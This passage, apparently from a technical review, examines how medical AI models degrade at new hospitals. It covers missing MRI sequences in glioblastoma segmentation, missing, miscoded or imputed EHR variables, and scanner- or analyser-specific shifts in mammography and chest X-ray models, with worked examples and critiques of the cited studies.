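The dedicated network, which never had a FLAIR scan, scored 0.935, about 0.02 below the ordinary model with all four sequences. So roughly 0.02 of the 0.35 drop reflects information that only FLAIR supplied, and the other 0.33 comes from running a four-sequence network with one channel blank.

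Random blanking recovered almost as much, and did not measurably lower scores when FLAIR was present. Öchsner and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.015 as equivalent, and the typical difference was under 0.0005. Blanking half of the training samples instead of 35% gave similar results. The dedicated network cannot use a FLAIR scan even when there is one. For patients who had one, it typically scored 0.017 lower for the whole tumour and 0.029 lower for oedema than the network trained with blanking.

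TumorSynth's low enhancing-tumour score is a weaker finding, since its developers built it for much more varied scans than these. Its results also show that a small volume error can hide inaccurate outlines. With FLAIR present, its average volume error was only 0.04 mL because wrongly included voxels cancelled out wrongly omitted ones, but its outlines overlapped less with the experts' than the other models' did.

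The study's main limitation is that every patient had a FLAIR scan. The team simulated missing scans by blanking them, in data that the BraTS organisers had already aligned, stripped of the skull and resampled to 1 mm voxels. This allows a controlled comparison, because the patient and the reference outline stay the same. But at a hospital, the patients without FLAIR may be those who were too ill to lie still, and their other scans may be poor as well. The study also covers only untreated glioblastoma and one missing sequence, and the team did not test blurred or incomplete FLAIR scans.

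The tumour core results are another reason for caution. Without FLAIR, the ordinary model in this study still scored 0.944 for the core, whereas DeepMedic scored 0.13 in the 2020 experiment. The newer model was trained on about nine times as many patients and tested on scans that closely resembled its training data, while DeepMedic already performed poorly on complete scans from an unfamiliar hospital. The effect of a missing sequence therefore depends on the model and hospital as well as on the sequence.

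### How the remedies work

Developers have tried several ways around the fixed first layer. These methods differ in what replaces the missing scan and in whether the network can use a type of scan that was not in its training data.

| Remedy | What happens when FLAIR is missing | Can it use a new type of scan? |
|---|---|---|
| Random blanking in training | The network receives zeros, as it sometimes did in training | No |
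| One model per input set | The hospital switches to a network built without FLAIR | No |
| Synthesis | A second network estimates FLAIR from the other scans | No |
| Shared encoder | The network combines whatever scans exist | Yes, if training included artificial contrasts |
| Any-sequence channel | The FLAIR channel stays blank | Yes, through an extra channel |

**Random blanking** sets some input channels to zero during training without changing the network's structure or the correct outline, so the network learns to produce that outline from the remaining scans. Eijgelaar and colleagues, who call this sparsified training, blanked T1, T2 and FLAIR independently, each with a 20% probability. For models trained on public data and one hospital's patients, this brought the median to at least 0.84 for every combination of missing scans. It made no significant difference to models whose training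 data came from several hospitals and already included many incomplete cases.

Pemberton, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences*, trained three networks with random blanking and tested them on 227 patients from hospitals outside the training data, 99 of whom genuinely lacked at least one sequence. None of the networks showed a significant difference between complete and incomplete cases. For whole glioblastomas, nnU-Net's median was 0.96 with incomplete scans and 0.94 with complete ones, while DeepMedic's was 0.80 and 0.85 respectively.

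This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the missing scans were harmless. The two groups contained different patients, and only 14 of those with low-grade tumours had complete scans, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. FLAIR was also rarely missing. Of the 1,731 patients in the full dataset, 204 lacked T1 and 186 lacked T2, but only 19 lacked FLAIR.

Grøvik, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Handling missing MRI sequences in deep learning segmentation of brain metastases*, trained networks on 100 patients at one hospital with four sequences, then tested them on 55 patients at another hospital whose protocol lacked one of the four. The network trained with blanking scored 0.795, compared with 0.774 for a network trained only on the three shared sequences, and it marked about half as many false lesions per patient (3.6 against 7.0, ignoring the smallest). In the glioblastoma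 study, blanking had scored slightly below the dedicated network. The metastasis task was easier in one respect, because the missing sequence was one of two contrast-enhanced T1 scans and the other was still available.

If only one particular sequence may be blanked, the network has to handle two possible input sets, but if any of four may be missing, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities*, tested four methods on all 15, using 260 BraTS studies. Their own method generates several candidate outlines and averages them. Its score for the whole tumour depended much more on which sequences were missing than on how many: 0.955 with all four, 0.904 with FLAIR alone, 0.766 with the other three together and 0.281 with only contrast-enhanced T1.

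Those scores come from images cropped around the known position of the tumour, which makes the task easier, so they are not directly comparable with the glioblastoma results. This makes the score of 0.766 without FLAIR more surprising, because Öchsner and colleagues reached 0.935 from the same three sequences. Nguyen and colleagues attribute their low score to the loss of FLAIR, which shows oedema best, but that cannot be the whole reason if another network scored so well without it. The score may also be low because a single network had to handle all 15 input sets, or because about half of the studies came from BraTS 2024, which covers gliomas after treatment, when surgery and radiation have changed the brain's appearance.

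**Training one model per input set** avoids that compromise. Ruffle and colleagues trained two nnU-Nets for each of the 15 combinations of sequences, one to find the whole tumour and one to divide it into tissue types. Whole-tumour scores ranged from 0.907 with T1 alone to 0.945 with all four sequences. Each network took about three and a half days to train, so training all 30 occupied eight graphics processors for 13 days. Each added sequence roughly doubles the number of combinations, and a hospital would have to check every network before using it.

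The hospital would also need a reliable way to choose between them. Öchsner and colleagues point out that if the software accepts a FLAIR scan too blurred to use, it will pick the four-sequence network and the original failure can return. A network trained with blanking doesn't require that choice, though it could also fail on a blurred scan that nobody has removed.

Results from the same 30 networks suggest that a simpler approach is to require fewer scans. Contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR together scored 0.943, almost the same as all four sequences, and took 4.9 minutes of scanning instead of 9.5. *Brain tumor segmentation using deep learning* (2025) also found that this pair performed comparably to the full set. A model that needs only two scans will run at more hospitals, although it still fails when one of the two is missing.

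**Synthesis** keeps the original segmentation network and gives it a plausible artificial scan instead of a grey block. A second network, trained on patients with complete scans, predicts the missing scan from the others, for example FLAIR from T1, contrast-enhanced T1 and T2. A variant in *Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* (2026) estimates the internal features that a contrast-enhanced scan would have produced, without generating the image.

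The artificial scan is computed from the other three, so the final outline still depends on only three real scans. Synthesis can therefore fix the mismatch with the network's weights, but it adds no new evidence about the patient. Hoffmann and colleagues add that these methods are prone to hallucination, producing convincing structures that do not exist. This seems more dangerous than a blank channel if a doctor mistakes the artificial scan for a real one.

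**Shared encoders** remove the fixed number of channels. In an early design, HeMIS, the network processes each sequence separately and then combines the results with simple statistics, as *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* (2025) describes. A mean can be taken over two scans as easily as over four, so nothing has to fill the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues go further and use the same weights for every scan. If f_i is the set of features from scan i and f̄ is the average over all the scans present, each layer computes

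f_i(new) = ½ (V ∗ f_i + W ∗ f̄) + b

where ∗ is convolution and V, W and b are learned. The number of weights no longer depends on the number of scans. Training on images with randomly altered or invented contrasts lets the network accept types of scan that it has never met. The team tested it on the normal anatomy of infants' brains, so its accuracy on tumours is unknown.

A plain average gives a poor scan the same influence as a good one. Lee, Wong and So (2026), in *Multi-scale Gaussian product-of-experts for missing sequence multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, instead have the network produce, for each sequence, an estimate μ_i and a variance σ_i² that expresses its uncertainty. The combined estimate is

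μ = Σ(μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ(1 / σ_i²)

so uncertain sequences count for less, and a missing one simply drops out of both sums.

Treating all scans alike can make segmentation less accurate, because a bright area means different things on different sequences. Addison, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Agnostic Input Channels Enable Segmentation of Brain lesions in Multimodal MRI*, measured this effect by shuffling the sequences between channels during training, so the network could not learn separate weights for each sequence. The Dice score fell from 0.913 to 0.795 for brain tumours and from 0.708 to 0.538 for multiple sclerosis. Newer designs may lose less accuracy. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, HeMIS averaged 0.617 over the 15 input sets, while UniME, a 2026 method that trains a shared encoder before it learns to combine sequences, had the best average at 0.754.

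**Any-sequence channels** are an attempt to have both. Addison and colleagues gave their network one channel for each sequence in any of its training datasets, filled with zeros when a patient lacked that sequence, plus an extra channel for any other sequence. They trained the extra channel on artificial sequences made by inverting, mixing and rescaling real ones. To test it, they removed FLAIR from all the training data and ran the network on white-matter lesions, which are easiest to see on FLAIR. Putting the FLAIR scan in the extra channel raised the score from 0.316 to 0.576.

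The method does not always work. On one set of stroke patients, the same design scored 0.51 when given only a diffusion scan, a type it had not been trained on. Adding FLAIR, a sequence it had been trained on, made its outline worse and lowered the score to 0.356, because the network had not learned to combine the two.

A follow-up by the same group suggests that the extra channel has to be trained in advance. In *BrainIAC*, Xu, Addison and colleagues (2026) tested a network on brain injuries using SWI, a sequence absent from its training data that shows some lesions invisible on FLAIR. The network updated itself as simulated users corrected its outlines. After one box and six clicks per patient, it scored 0.587 without SWI, 0.587 with SWI in a new, untrained channel, and 0.610 with SWI in the pretrained channel. When the team filled the pretrained channel with zeros, the score was 0.586,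 so the small gain came from the SWI scan.

### What the remaining scans cannot show

If two patients have identical T1 and T2 scans but different lesions that only FLAIR would reveal, any method without FLAIR must give both patients the same outline. A network can learn which lesion is more likely, but not which patient has it. Losing FLAIR hardly matters in untreated glioblastoma, since the other sequences show most of the same tissue. Contrast-enhanced T1 is harder to replace because the contrast agent leaks out where a tumour has damaged the blood vessels, and scans taken without it show that leakage only indirectly.

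In 2023, Ruffle and colleagues were optimistic about segmenting tumours without a contrast scan. Their networks reached Dice scores of 0.756 to 0.790 for enhancing tumour, and the predicted volumes followed the true ones closely, with an R² of at least 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). Those results came largely from BraTS gliomas.

The group's later and much broader study, *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026), used 11,089 scanning sessions from four countries. These covered children and adults, and several kinds of tumour before and after treatment. On 1,109 held-out sessions, R² for volume was 0.859. The best network detected 91.5% of the cases with enhancing tumour, but it also reported enhancement in about a quarter of those without any. Its outline reached a Dice score of 0.7 in only half of the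 enhancing cases. Only nine of the 20 children's cases reached 0.3.

Eleven radiologists tried the same task on part of the test set. Their majority vote had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 83% for the network on the full test set. However, the radiologists never do this task in practice and had no clinical history to work from. The network evidently extracts information from ordinary scans that specialists miss. Ruffle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it cannot replace a contrast scan, and suggest using it to identify patients who should have one.

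## Patient-record models when variables are missing or recorded differently

A tumour network cannot run when an MRI sequence is missing unless someone fills the empty channel. Patient-record models usually still run when values are missing, because gaps are normal even at the training hospital and the software fills them by a set rule. If a new hospital never records one of the variables, the same rule fills the entire column, and the scores look no different from reliable ones.

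### How a measurement reaches the model

Any of the steps that turn a blood test into a model input can differ at a new hospital. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and a high level is a warning sign in sepsis. Before a model can use it, a doctor has to order the test and a laboratory has to measure it. Software then stores the result under a code, with a unit, and a programmer matches that code to the column the model expects. If there is no result, the software fills in an estimate, which is called imputation.

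Many values are missing because nobody ordered the test. In intensive-care records from Boston, Xiang, Restrepo and colleagues (2026, *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding*) found sodium missing on about 7% of patient-days and arterial oxygen saturation on more than 88%. The number of recorded tests also varies between hospitals. In *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025), which covers six hospitals, the typical patient had 25 laboratory events on record at the four development hospitals but 15 at one of the other two, although similar shares died within a year (24.4% and 26.5%). Either doctors there ordered fewer tests or fewer results reached the research database. A model may also learn from doctors' ordering habits.

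Sites also differ in how they take measurements. Azam and Singh (2025) point out in *When Validation Fails* that staff take manual readings in response to a patient's condition, whereas a monitor takes them regardless. A daily average of manual readings may therefore give extra weight to the hours when the patient looked unwell.

The same event can then end up under different codes. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Heterogeneous Electronic Health Records Systems via Text-Based Code Embedding*, give the example of a nitroglycerin infusion. The eICU database stores it as the text "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)", while Boston's MIMIC-III has three item numbers for it, from two bedside systems. Many hospitals code laboratory tests with an international system called LOINC, in which each code specifies details such as the substance, the type of sample and the measurement method. Hospital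 records often lack some of these details. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, cite earlier findings that 6% to 19% of laboratory tests could not be assigned a LOINC code for this reason.

Units are another source of error. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which describes an international kidney-disease dataset, lists eight units for creatinine alone. *A semi-supervised approach for rapidly creating clinical biomarker phenotypes* reports that 49% of measurements of FEV1, a test of lung function, had no unit in UK primary-care records. Units were also missing for 78% of blood pressure measurements, but this matters less because nearly everyone measures blood pressure in the same unit.

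A correctly coded variable can still have misleading values. The routine records used in *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* contained a "0" wherever a laboratory result was unavailable. Some glucose values were recorded in mmol/L multiplied by ten. An entry of "45" therefore meant 4.5 mmol/L, or 81 mg/dL, which is normal, but a model that takes glucose in mg/dL would treat it as dangerously low blood sugar.

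### What a wrong or filled-in value does to the prediction

Suppose a model has a single input, lactate in mmol/L, and calculates

risk = sigmoid(−4 + 0.6 × lactate)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The median lactate in the training data was 1.5. Here is what happens to two patients, one very ill and one healthy, under different recording practices:

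| True lactate | What the model receives | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 mmol/L | 6 | 40% |
| 6 mmol/L | 1.5, the training median, because the hospital supplies no lactate | 4% |
| 6 mmol/L | 0, the hospital's placeholder for "no result" | 2% |
| 1 mmol/L | 1 | 3% |
| 1 mmol/L | 9, the same result in mg/dL | 80% |

The very ill patient's predicted risk falls from 40% to 4%, although nothing about the patient has changed. At a hospital that supplies no lactate values, the model predicts 4% for every patient, so it cannot rank them and its AUROC is 0.5. A real model could still use other inputs to distinguish patients, but it would lose any information that only lactate provided.

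Filling in the median also worsens calibration. If nine in ten patients have a lactate of 1.5 and one in ten has a lactate of 6, their average risk is 0.9 × 4.3% + 0.1 × 40.1%, or 7.9%. With the median filled in, the model gives every patient a risk of 4.3%, so it predicts little more than half of the cases that will occur. The median is close to a typical patient's lactate, but it leaves out the few patients with high values, who account for half of the risk. A model fitted without lactate would learn to predict 7.9%.

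More elaborate imputation methods estimate lactate from the patient's other results. But if the new hospital never measures lactate, the formula must come from the training hospital, and no one can check it against local patients.

### Blood pressure with 16 of 22 inputs

Azam and Singh directly tested how far missing inputs explain a model's failure. They trained a model on MIMIC-III to estimate a patient's average blood pressure during an intensive-care stay from 22 inputs, which included vital signs and laboratory results but no direct blood-pressure readings. They then applied it to 1,060 patients from eICU. eICU had only 16 of the 22 inputs, so the software filled in the other six with medians from MIMIC-III.

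The study measures accuracy with R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a patient's true pressure, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average pressure in the test group. A perfect model scores 1. Giving every patient the group average scores 0, and a negative value is worse than that. For systolic pressure, Azam and Singh report a fall from 0.248 in Boston to −0.024 in eICU.

To test whether the six missing inputs explained the first model's poor performance in eICU, the team trained a second model on only the 16 shared inputs, using patients with complete data. In Boston it scored 0.214, which suggests that the other six inputs had added little. In eICU it scored −0.115, worse than the first model, even though it needed no imputed values. The 22-input model's score barely changed with two more sophisticated imputation methods (−0.004 and −0.016).

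Missing inputs therefore cannot be the only cause. A model can have every variable it needs and still fail because the variables relate differently to the outcome, or because pressures at the new hospitals are higher or lower overall. Azam and Singh conclude that the barriers are fundamental, but their results do not rule out a simple overall shift in pressure. A constant error of b lowers R² by b² divided by the variance of the true pressures. From the reported figures, an offset of about 9 mmHg would account for the whole drop from 0.214 to −0.115, and local data could easily correct it. Recalibration raised R² to 0.024, but they fitted it to Boston patients, so it could not have captured an offset specific to eICU.

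The study has other weaknesses. The model is an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network, and it explained only a quarter of the variation in the setting where it was developed, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its external results are also inconsistent. The 16-input model has a lower R² than the 22-input model but also a smaller typical error (17.32 mmHg against 18.69), which is impossible if both were tested on the same patients. Either the two tests used different patients or one of the figures is wrong. The paper also gives two values, −0.115 and −0.170, for what seems to be the same uncorrected model. The claim that the 16-input model did worse than the 22-input model is therefore doubtful. It is more certain that both failed, since every uncorrected version had a negative R² in eICU.

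### Dialysis survival at two Los Angeles hospitals

In a second study, far more of the inputs failed to match. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* (Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines a slow form of dialysis for patients too ill for the ordinary kind. The model predicts whether a patient will recover kidney function or move to ordinary dialysis, rather than die or move to comfort care. A model trained at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had an AUROC of 0.835 there and 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai, in the same city.

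Zamanzadeh and colleagues derived 2,302 candidate inputs from UCLA's records, and 626 remained when they kept only those that both hospitals had. Where Cedars-Sinai lacked an input, the software gave every patient there the UCLA average, or the most common category. The inputs also included how many times staff had measured each variable, and UCLA had more laboratory results per patient. This mismatch remained even though the team had matched the names of all vital signs and drugs and most laboratory tests, and had converted the units.

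Performance also fell in the other direction, when a model trained at Cedars-Sinai was used at UCLA, even though UCLA's record was larger. The same matching found only 662 of Cedars-Sinai's 1,287 candidate inputs at UCLA, so nearly half were missing there.

It is unclear how much of the 0.2 drop comes from imputed columns. The main results do not include a UCLA-trained model limited to shared inputs, the comparison Azam and Singh made. The final models used only some of the candidate inputs, so the share of missing inputs among those used could be larger or smaller than the share among all candidates. These were decision-tree and regression models, but a neural network would have received the same imputed columns.

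### Shared variables and common standards

The simplest remedy is to use only variables that every hospital has. Zamanzadeh and colleagues did this in their final model, which used 556 shared inputs and was trained on patients from both hospitals. It reached 0.796 at Cedars-Sinai, far above the transferred model's 0.633. At UCLA it reached 0.770, below the 0.835 of UCLA's own model, which used the hospital's full set of inputs. Part of the gain at Cedars-Sinai must come from training on its patients, so the result does not isolate the effect of using shared inputs.

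Hospitals also share fewer variables as more of them join. If each of ten hospitals lacks a random 5% of a model's 86 variables, only about 51 will be available at all ten. The missing variables may include the specialised tests that are most informative about very ill patients.

Common data standards give each kind of information an agreed place and code, with the aim of keeping more of the record. OMOP, a widely used common data model, defines a set of tables and standard medical concepts. FHIR defines a format for exchanging records, and MEDS stores a record as a simple list of timed events. With such a standard, a hospital converts its data once instead of once for every model.

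Converting records to a common format does not guarantee that the numbers are comparable. In *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues worked with more than 3.1 billion laboratory records from 55 US organisations. The records were already in OMOP form, but the team still had to group similar concepts, convert units and infer missing units for the 52 variables they needed. Hospitals that follow the same FHIR laboratory profile can also record results differently. According to *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement*, some enter a text code where a number belongs, often to mark an invalid measurement, and some use in-house codes that other hospitals cannot interpret.

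Software can repair many of these errors. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, of the data company ConcertAI, checked 6.3 billion laboratory records of cancer patients and found the expected unit in 73.1%. Many of the rest probably had an equivalent unit under another name, but about 7% had none. Their program corrects a unit only if the corrected result falls in a plausible range. For example, a glucose of "120 g/dL" would convert to an impossible 120,000 mg/dL, so the program changes the unit to mg/dL, on the assumption that someone left out the "m".

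After this repair, 99.7% of records had the expected unit. That figure measures agreement with the company's own table, not with what the laboratory originally measured. A plausibility check also cannot always identify the correct unit. For example, a lactate of 9 with no unit is normal in mg/dL but a sign of severe illness in mmol/L, and both are believable in intensive care.

*A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, which draws on German university hospitals, concludes that only the individual centres can assign LOINC codes and units adequately, because the task requires familiarity with the local laboratory. Even correctly assigned codes may differ between centres. One centre may file C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, under the code for "serum or plasma" and another under the code for "serum, plasma or blood", and someone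 then has to decide that the two are the same variable.

Standardising can also discard information, as *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data* warns. In *EHR2Trace* (2026), a record-conversion system, the OMOP export follows the standard's rules strictly and leaves out details that do not belong to a recorded visit. The MEDS export keeps the hospital's original code when no standard one exists, but a model trained elsewhere may not recognise that code.

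### Marking a value as missing, or leaving it out

A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a value is absent and 0 otherwise. It removes the ambiguity of the imputed value, since the model can now tell a measured lactate of 1.5 from an imputed one. With an indicator m, the invented model becomes

risk = sigmoid(−4 + 0.6 × lactate + b × m)

and training sets the weight b. If doctors at the training hospital skip the test in patients who look well, b will be negative. Say it is −1. At a hospital that supplies no lactate, the very ill patient now scores 1.6% instead of 4%, so the indicator has made the error worse. It helps only where a missing value has the same meaning as it had in training.

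AID-MAE, a neural network developed by Xiang and colleagues, processes only the values that exist, each with its time and a label for its position in the table. During training, it also hides some known values and learns to reconstruct them. The team compared it with DuETT, a network that fills each gap with a zero and adds a marker. They trained both networks on MIMIC-IV and then transferred them to the PhysioNet 2012 dataset, which has far fewer laboratory tests and no data on vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure.

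With the networks frozen and only a simple classifier trained on the new data, AID-MAE scored 0.731 for predicting death and DuETT scored 0.709. For kidney injury, the scores were 0.697 and 0.662. Retraining the whole networks on the new data reduced AID-MAE's lead over DuETT to less than 0.01. XGBoost, trained only on the new dataset, scored slightly below the retrained AID-MAE for death (0.769 versus 0.786) and about the same for kidney injury (0.771 versus 0.770).

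Leaving values out therefore seems to help most when a hospital has little data for retraining. Xiang and colleagues do not show that the second dataset comes from a different hospital, so their test is better evidence about missing columns than about transfer between hospitals.

### Reading the record as text

Hospitals that use different codes may still describe an event in similar words. A conventional network learns a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each code, so a code absent from the training data starts with a random vector. Hur, Lee and colleagues replaced each code with its written description and passed the words through a text encoder, so "nitroglycerin" produces a similar vector whichever item number a hospital uses.

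Their approach still required someone to choose matching columns in each database. Hur, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *GenHPF*, removed most of that work by writing out the column names too. A lactate result might become "lab test, item name lactate, value 6.0, unit mmol/L". The network then works in two stages:

m_i = f(words of event i)

prediction = g((m_1, t_1), …, (m_N, t_N))

The network first turns each event in a patient's record into a vector, then combines the vectors with the times of the events. It receives numbers as separate digits, each marked with its place, so it can distinguish the first 1 in 1351 from the last. Because it also receives column names as words, no one needs to match eICU's "labResult" with MIMIC-III's "VALUENUM".

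The team compared this method with a similar network that uses codes. The figures are average AUROCs over 12 prediction tasks:

| Trained on → tested on | Codes, no local training | Text, no local training | Codes, after local training | Text, after local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV → eICU | 0.505 | 0.610 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| eICU → MIMIC-IV | 0.535 | 0.611 | 0.836 | 0.839 |
| MIMIC-IV → MIMIC-III | 0.525 | 0.729 | 0.832 | 0.838 |

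Without local training, the code-based network performed close to chance, as expected if most of its vectors were random. The text-based network did better, but its score of 0.61 is still too low to be useful and about 0.2 below what it achieved after training on the new data. With full local training, the text-based network's advantage shrank to 0.006 or less.

The last row shows an easier test, because MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same hospital and overlap in time, and some patients may appear in both. Even in this test, the text-based network scored 0.11 lower before local training than after it, so common wording solves only part of the problem.

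Text input also requires the hospitals to use the same language. Long descriptions need more computing power than codes, so the team used only laboratory tests, prescriptions and infusions. The network processes "mg/dL" as text and does not convert the value. Unless its training data included lactate in both units, it has no basis for treating 54 mg/dL and 6 mmol/L as the same result.

Models that use doctors' notes can also transfer very well when the task is easy. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a model at each of two Boston hospitals and tested it at the other, with AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.968. The models used keyword counts from notes, diagnosis codes and medications. On the two hospitals' combined data, a model using only notes scored 0.964, compared with 0.646 for one using only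 diagnosis codes.

The task, however, was to identify notes that described the patient as having heart failure. The strongest predictors were "CHF" and "congestive heart failure", which mean the same at both hospitals. A model that predicts an event before anyone has recorded it cannot rely on such explicit mentions.

### Treating the record as a list of events

The other way to avoid fixed columns is to give the network a patient's history as a list of events in time order, much as a language model takes a sequence of words. If nobody measured lactate, the list has no lactate event, so there is no empty cell to fill. GenHPF does this, writing each event out in words. Other systems, including some large pretrained record models, represent each type of event with a token from a fixed vocabulary.

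A fixed vocabulary brings back the problem of unfamiliar codes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, trained such networks to predict the next event in records from a children's hospital in Toronto, then applied them to adult patients in Boston. Although both hospitals' data were in MEDS format, with concepts mapped to OMOP, the Toronto vocabulary had no match for 69.8% of the Boston data.

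The loss of performance was surprisingly small. Over 13 tasks, the best Toronto network had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a network trained from scratch in Boston. The Toronto network stayed frozen, but the team trained a classifier for each task on all the available Boston training admissions. The result is therefore encouraging for hospitals with plenty of labelled cases, but it is little evidence of how the network would perform at a hospital with none. The patients also changed from children to adults at the same time as the hospital and vocabulary changed, so Guo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed to the loss.

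The way a network represents a number also affects its performance. The best version used one token for both the test and the result's decile, such as "glucose, eighth decile". This beat separate tokens for test and value by 0.008 AUROC at both hospitals. But the deciles came from Toronto's patients, and a creatinine level that is normal for an adult would rank high among children. The decile will also be wrong if the new hospital reports results in another unit.

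Adding the times at which staff ordered a test, collected the sample and reported the result raised AUROC by 0.007 in Toronto but did not help in Boston, whose records lacked these times. Guo and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise aligning vocabularies before using such a model at another hospital, so someone still has to do much of the mapping work that event lists seemed to avoid.

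## How local protocols change what an input means

A model can fail at a new hospital even when it receives every input in the right format and unit, because the same input is associated with a different risk there; that is, p(y|x) has changed.

Local practice can change what an input means in three ways. Hospitals use different scanners, image-processing settings and laboratory analysers, so their measurements differ. They care for patients differently, which affects who gets a test and how soon treatment starts. They also define outcomes differently, so a patient who counts as a case at one hospital may not count at another. Moving a model to another hospital usually changes all three together, and the most informative studies come close to changing only one.

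### Scanners, analysers and record software

Even routine blood tests vary between hospitals, which Lasko and colleagues attribute partly to differences in measurement and reference values. Suppose a second hospital uses the invented lactate model, risk = sigmoid(−4 + 0.6 × lactate), but its analyser reads lactate 20% too high. A patient with a true lactate of 5 mmol/L has a risk of 27%, but the analyser reports 6 and the model gives 40%. Every reading rises by the same proportion, so the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC doesn't change. But calibration gets worse, and a cut-off chosen at the first hospital triggers more alerts.

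Something similar happens with mammograms. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial cancer-detection program on 22,673 screening mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen, taken on machines from three manufacturers. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. Across all the machines, a cut-off of 23 gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity.

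| Machine | Median score, all women | Median score, cancers found at screening | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Machine's own best cut-off | Sensitivity at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 75 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 74 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 28 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% |

Differences between the women do not explain the low Philips scores, which still averaged about 10 points below those of the other machines after adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics. At the common cut-off, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers in the Philips group, whereas radiologists had found 33 of the 35 at screening. An executive of the manufacturer said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

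Mammograms from Philips machines score lower whether or not there is a cancer, so a cut-off of 23 is a stricter test for them. At that cut-off, specificity was 95% on Philips machines, compared with 77% to 78% on the others. Separate cut-offs corrected part of the problem and reduced the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%.

Blum and colleagues think the program performed poorly on the Philips machine even with a cut-off chosen for that machine, and suggest that some screening programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines. But 35 cancers are too few to show whether the program ranks Philips images less well or needs an even lower cut-off. The team also chose the cut-offs on the same mammograms used for testing, which tends to make the results look slightly too good.

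Google's mammography system also needed a new cut-off when researchers tried it on current patients at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Even machines of the same type may produce different images if their acquisition or processing settings differ. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) audited these settings across the UK because they may affect the output of AI software (*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*).

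New record software can disrupt a model even at the hospital where it was trained. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of the MIMIC databases, replaced its intensive-care record system. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues studied the effect on models that predict death in intensive care from the first 24 hours of data in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019). They used 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012. For each year from 2003, they trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that year's patients.

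With the hospital's own item codes as inputs, the AUROC of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) fell by as much as 0.29 from its 2003 level, and that of an LSTM (a type of recurrent neural network) fell by up to 0.22. Absent inputs caused most of this decline, because the new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for example, moved from item 211 to item 220045. When experts grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, the largest drops shrank to 0.06 for the random forest and 0.13 for the LSTM.

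These smaller drops are a closer but still rough estimate of the effect of changing practice. The patients also changed over the decade, and picking the worst of several years exaggerates the drop because some of the variation between years is chance.

Ordinary testing had hidden the problem. The random forest with the original codes scored 0.82 when Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years together before splitting the data, but averaged 0.76 when they tested it on future years.

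### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

Differences in equipment can also give a network a shortcut, a signal that predicts the outcome at the training hospital without reflecting the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH, 112,120 images), Mount Sinai Hospital (42,396) and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care (3,807). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

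| Training data | Internal AUROC | Tested at | External AUROC | Clearly worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai | 0.695 | Yes |
| NIH | 0.750 | Indiana | 0.725 | No |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH | 0.717 | Yes |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | Indiana | 0.756 | No |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | Indiana | 0.815 | Yes |

External performance was significantly worse in three of the five comparisons. The other two are inconclusive because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to reliably detect a moderate drop in performance.

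Training a network on both NIH and Mount Sinai data did not make it noticeably better at recognising pneumonia within either hospital. Its internal AUROC of 0.931 was by far the highest, but it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, almost the same as the networks trained at each hospital.

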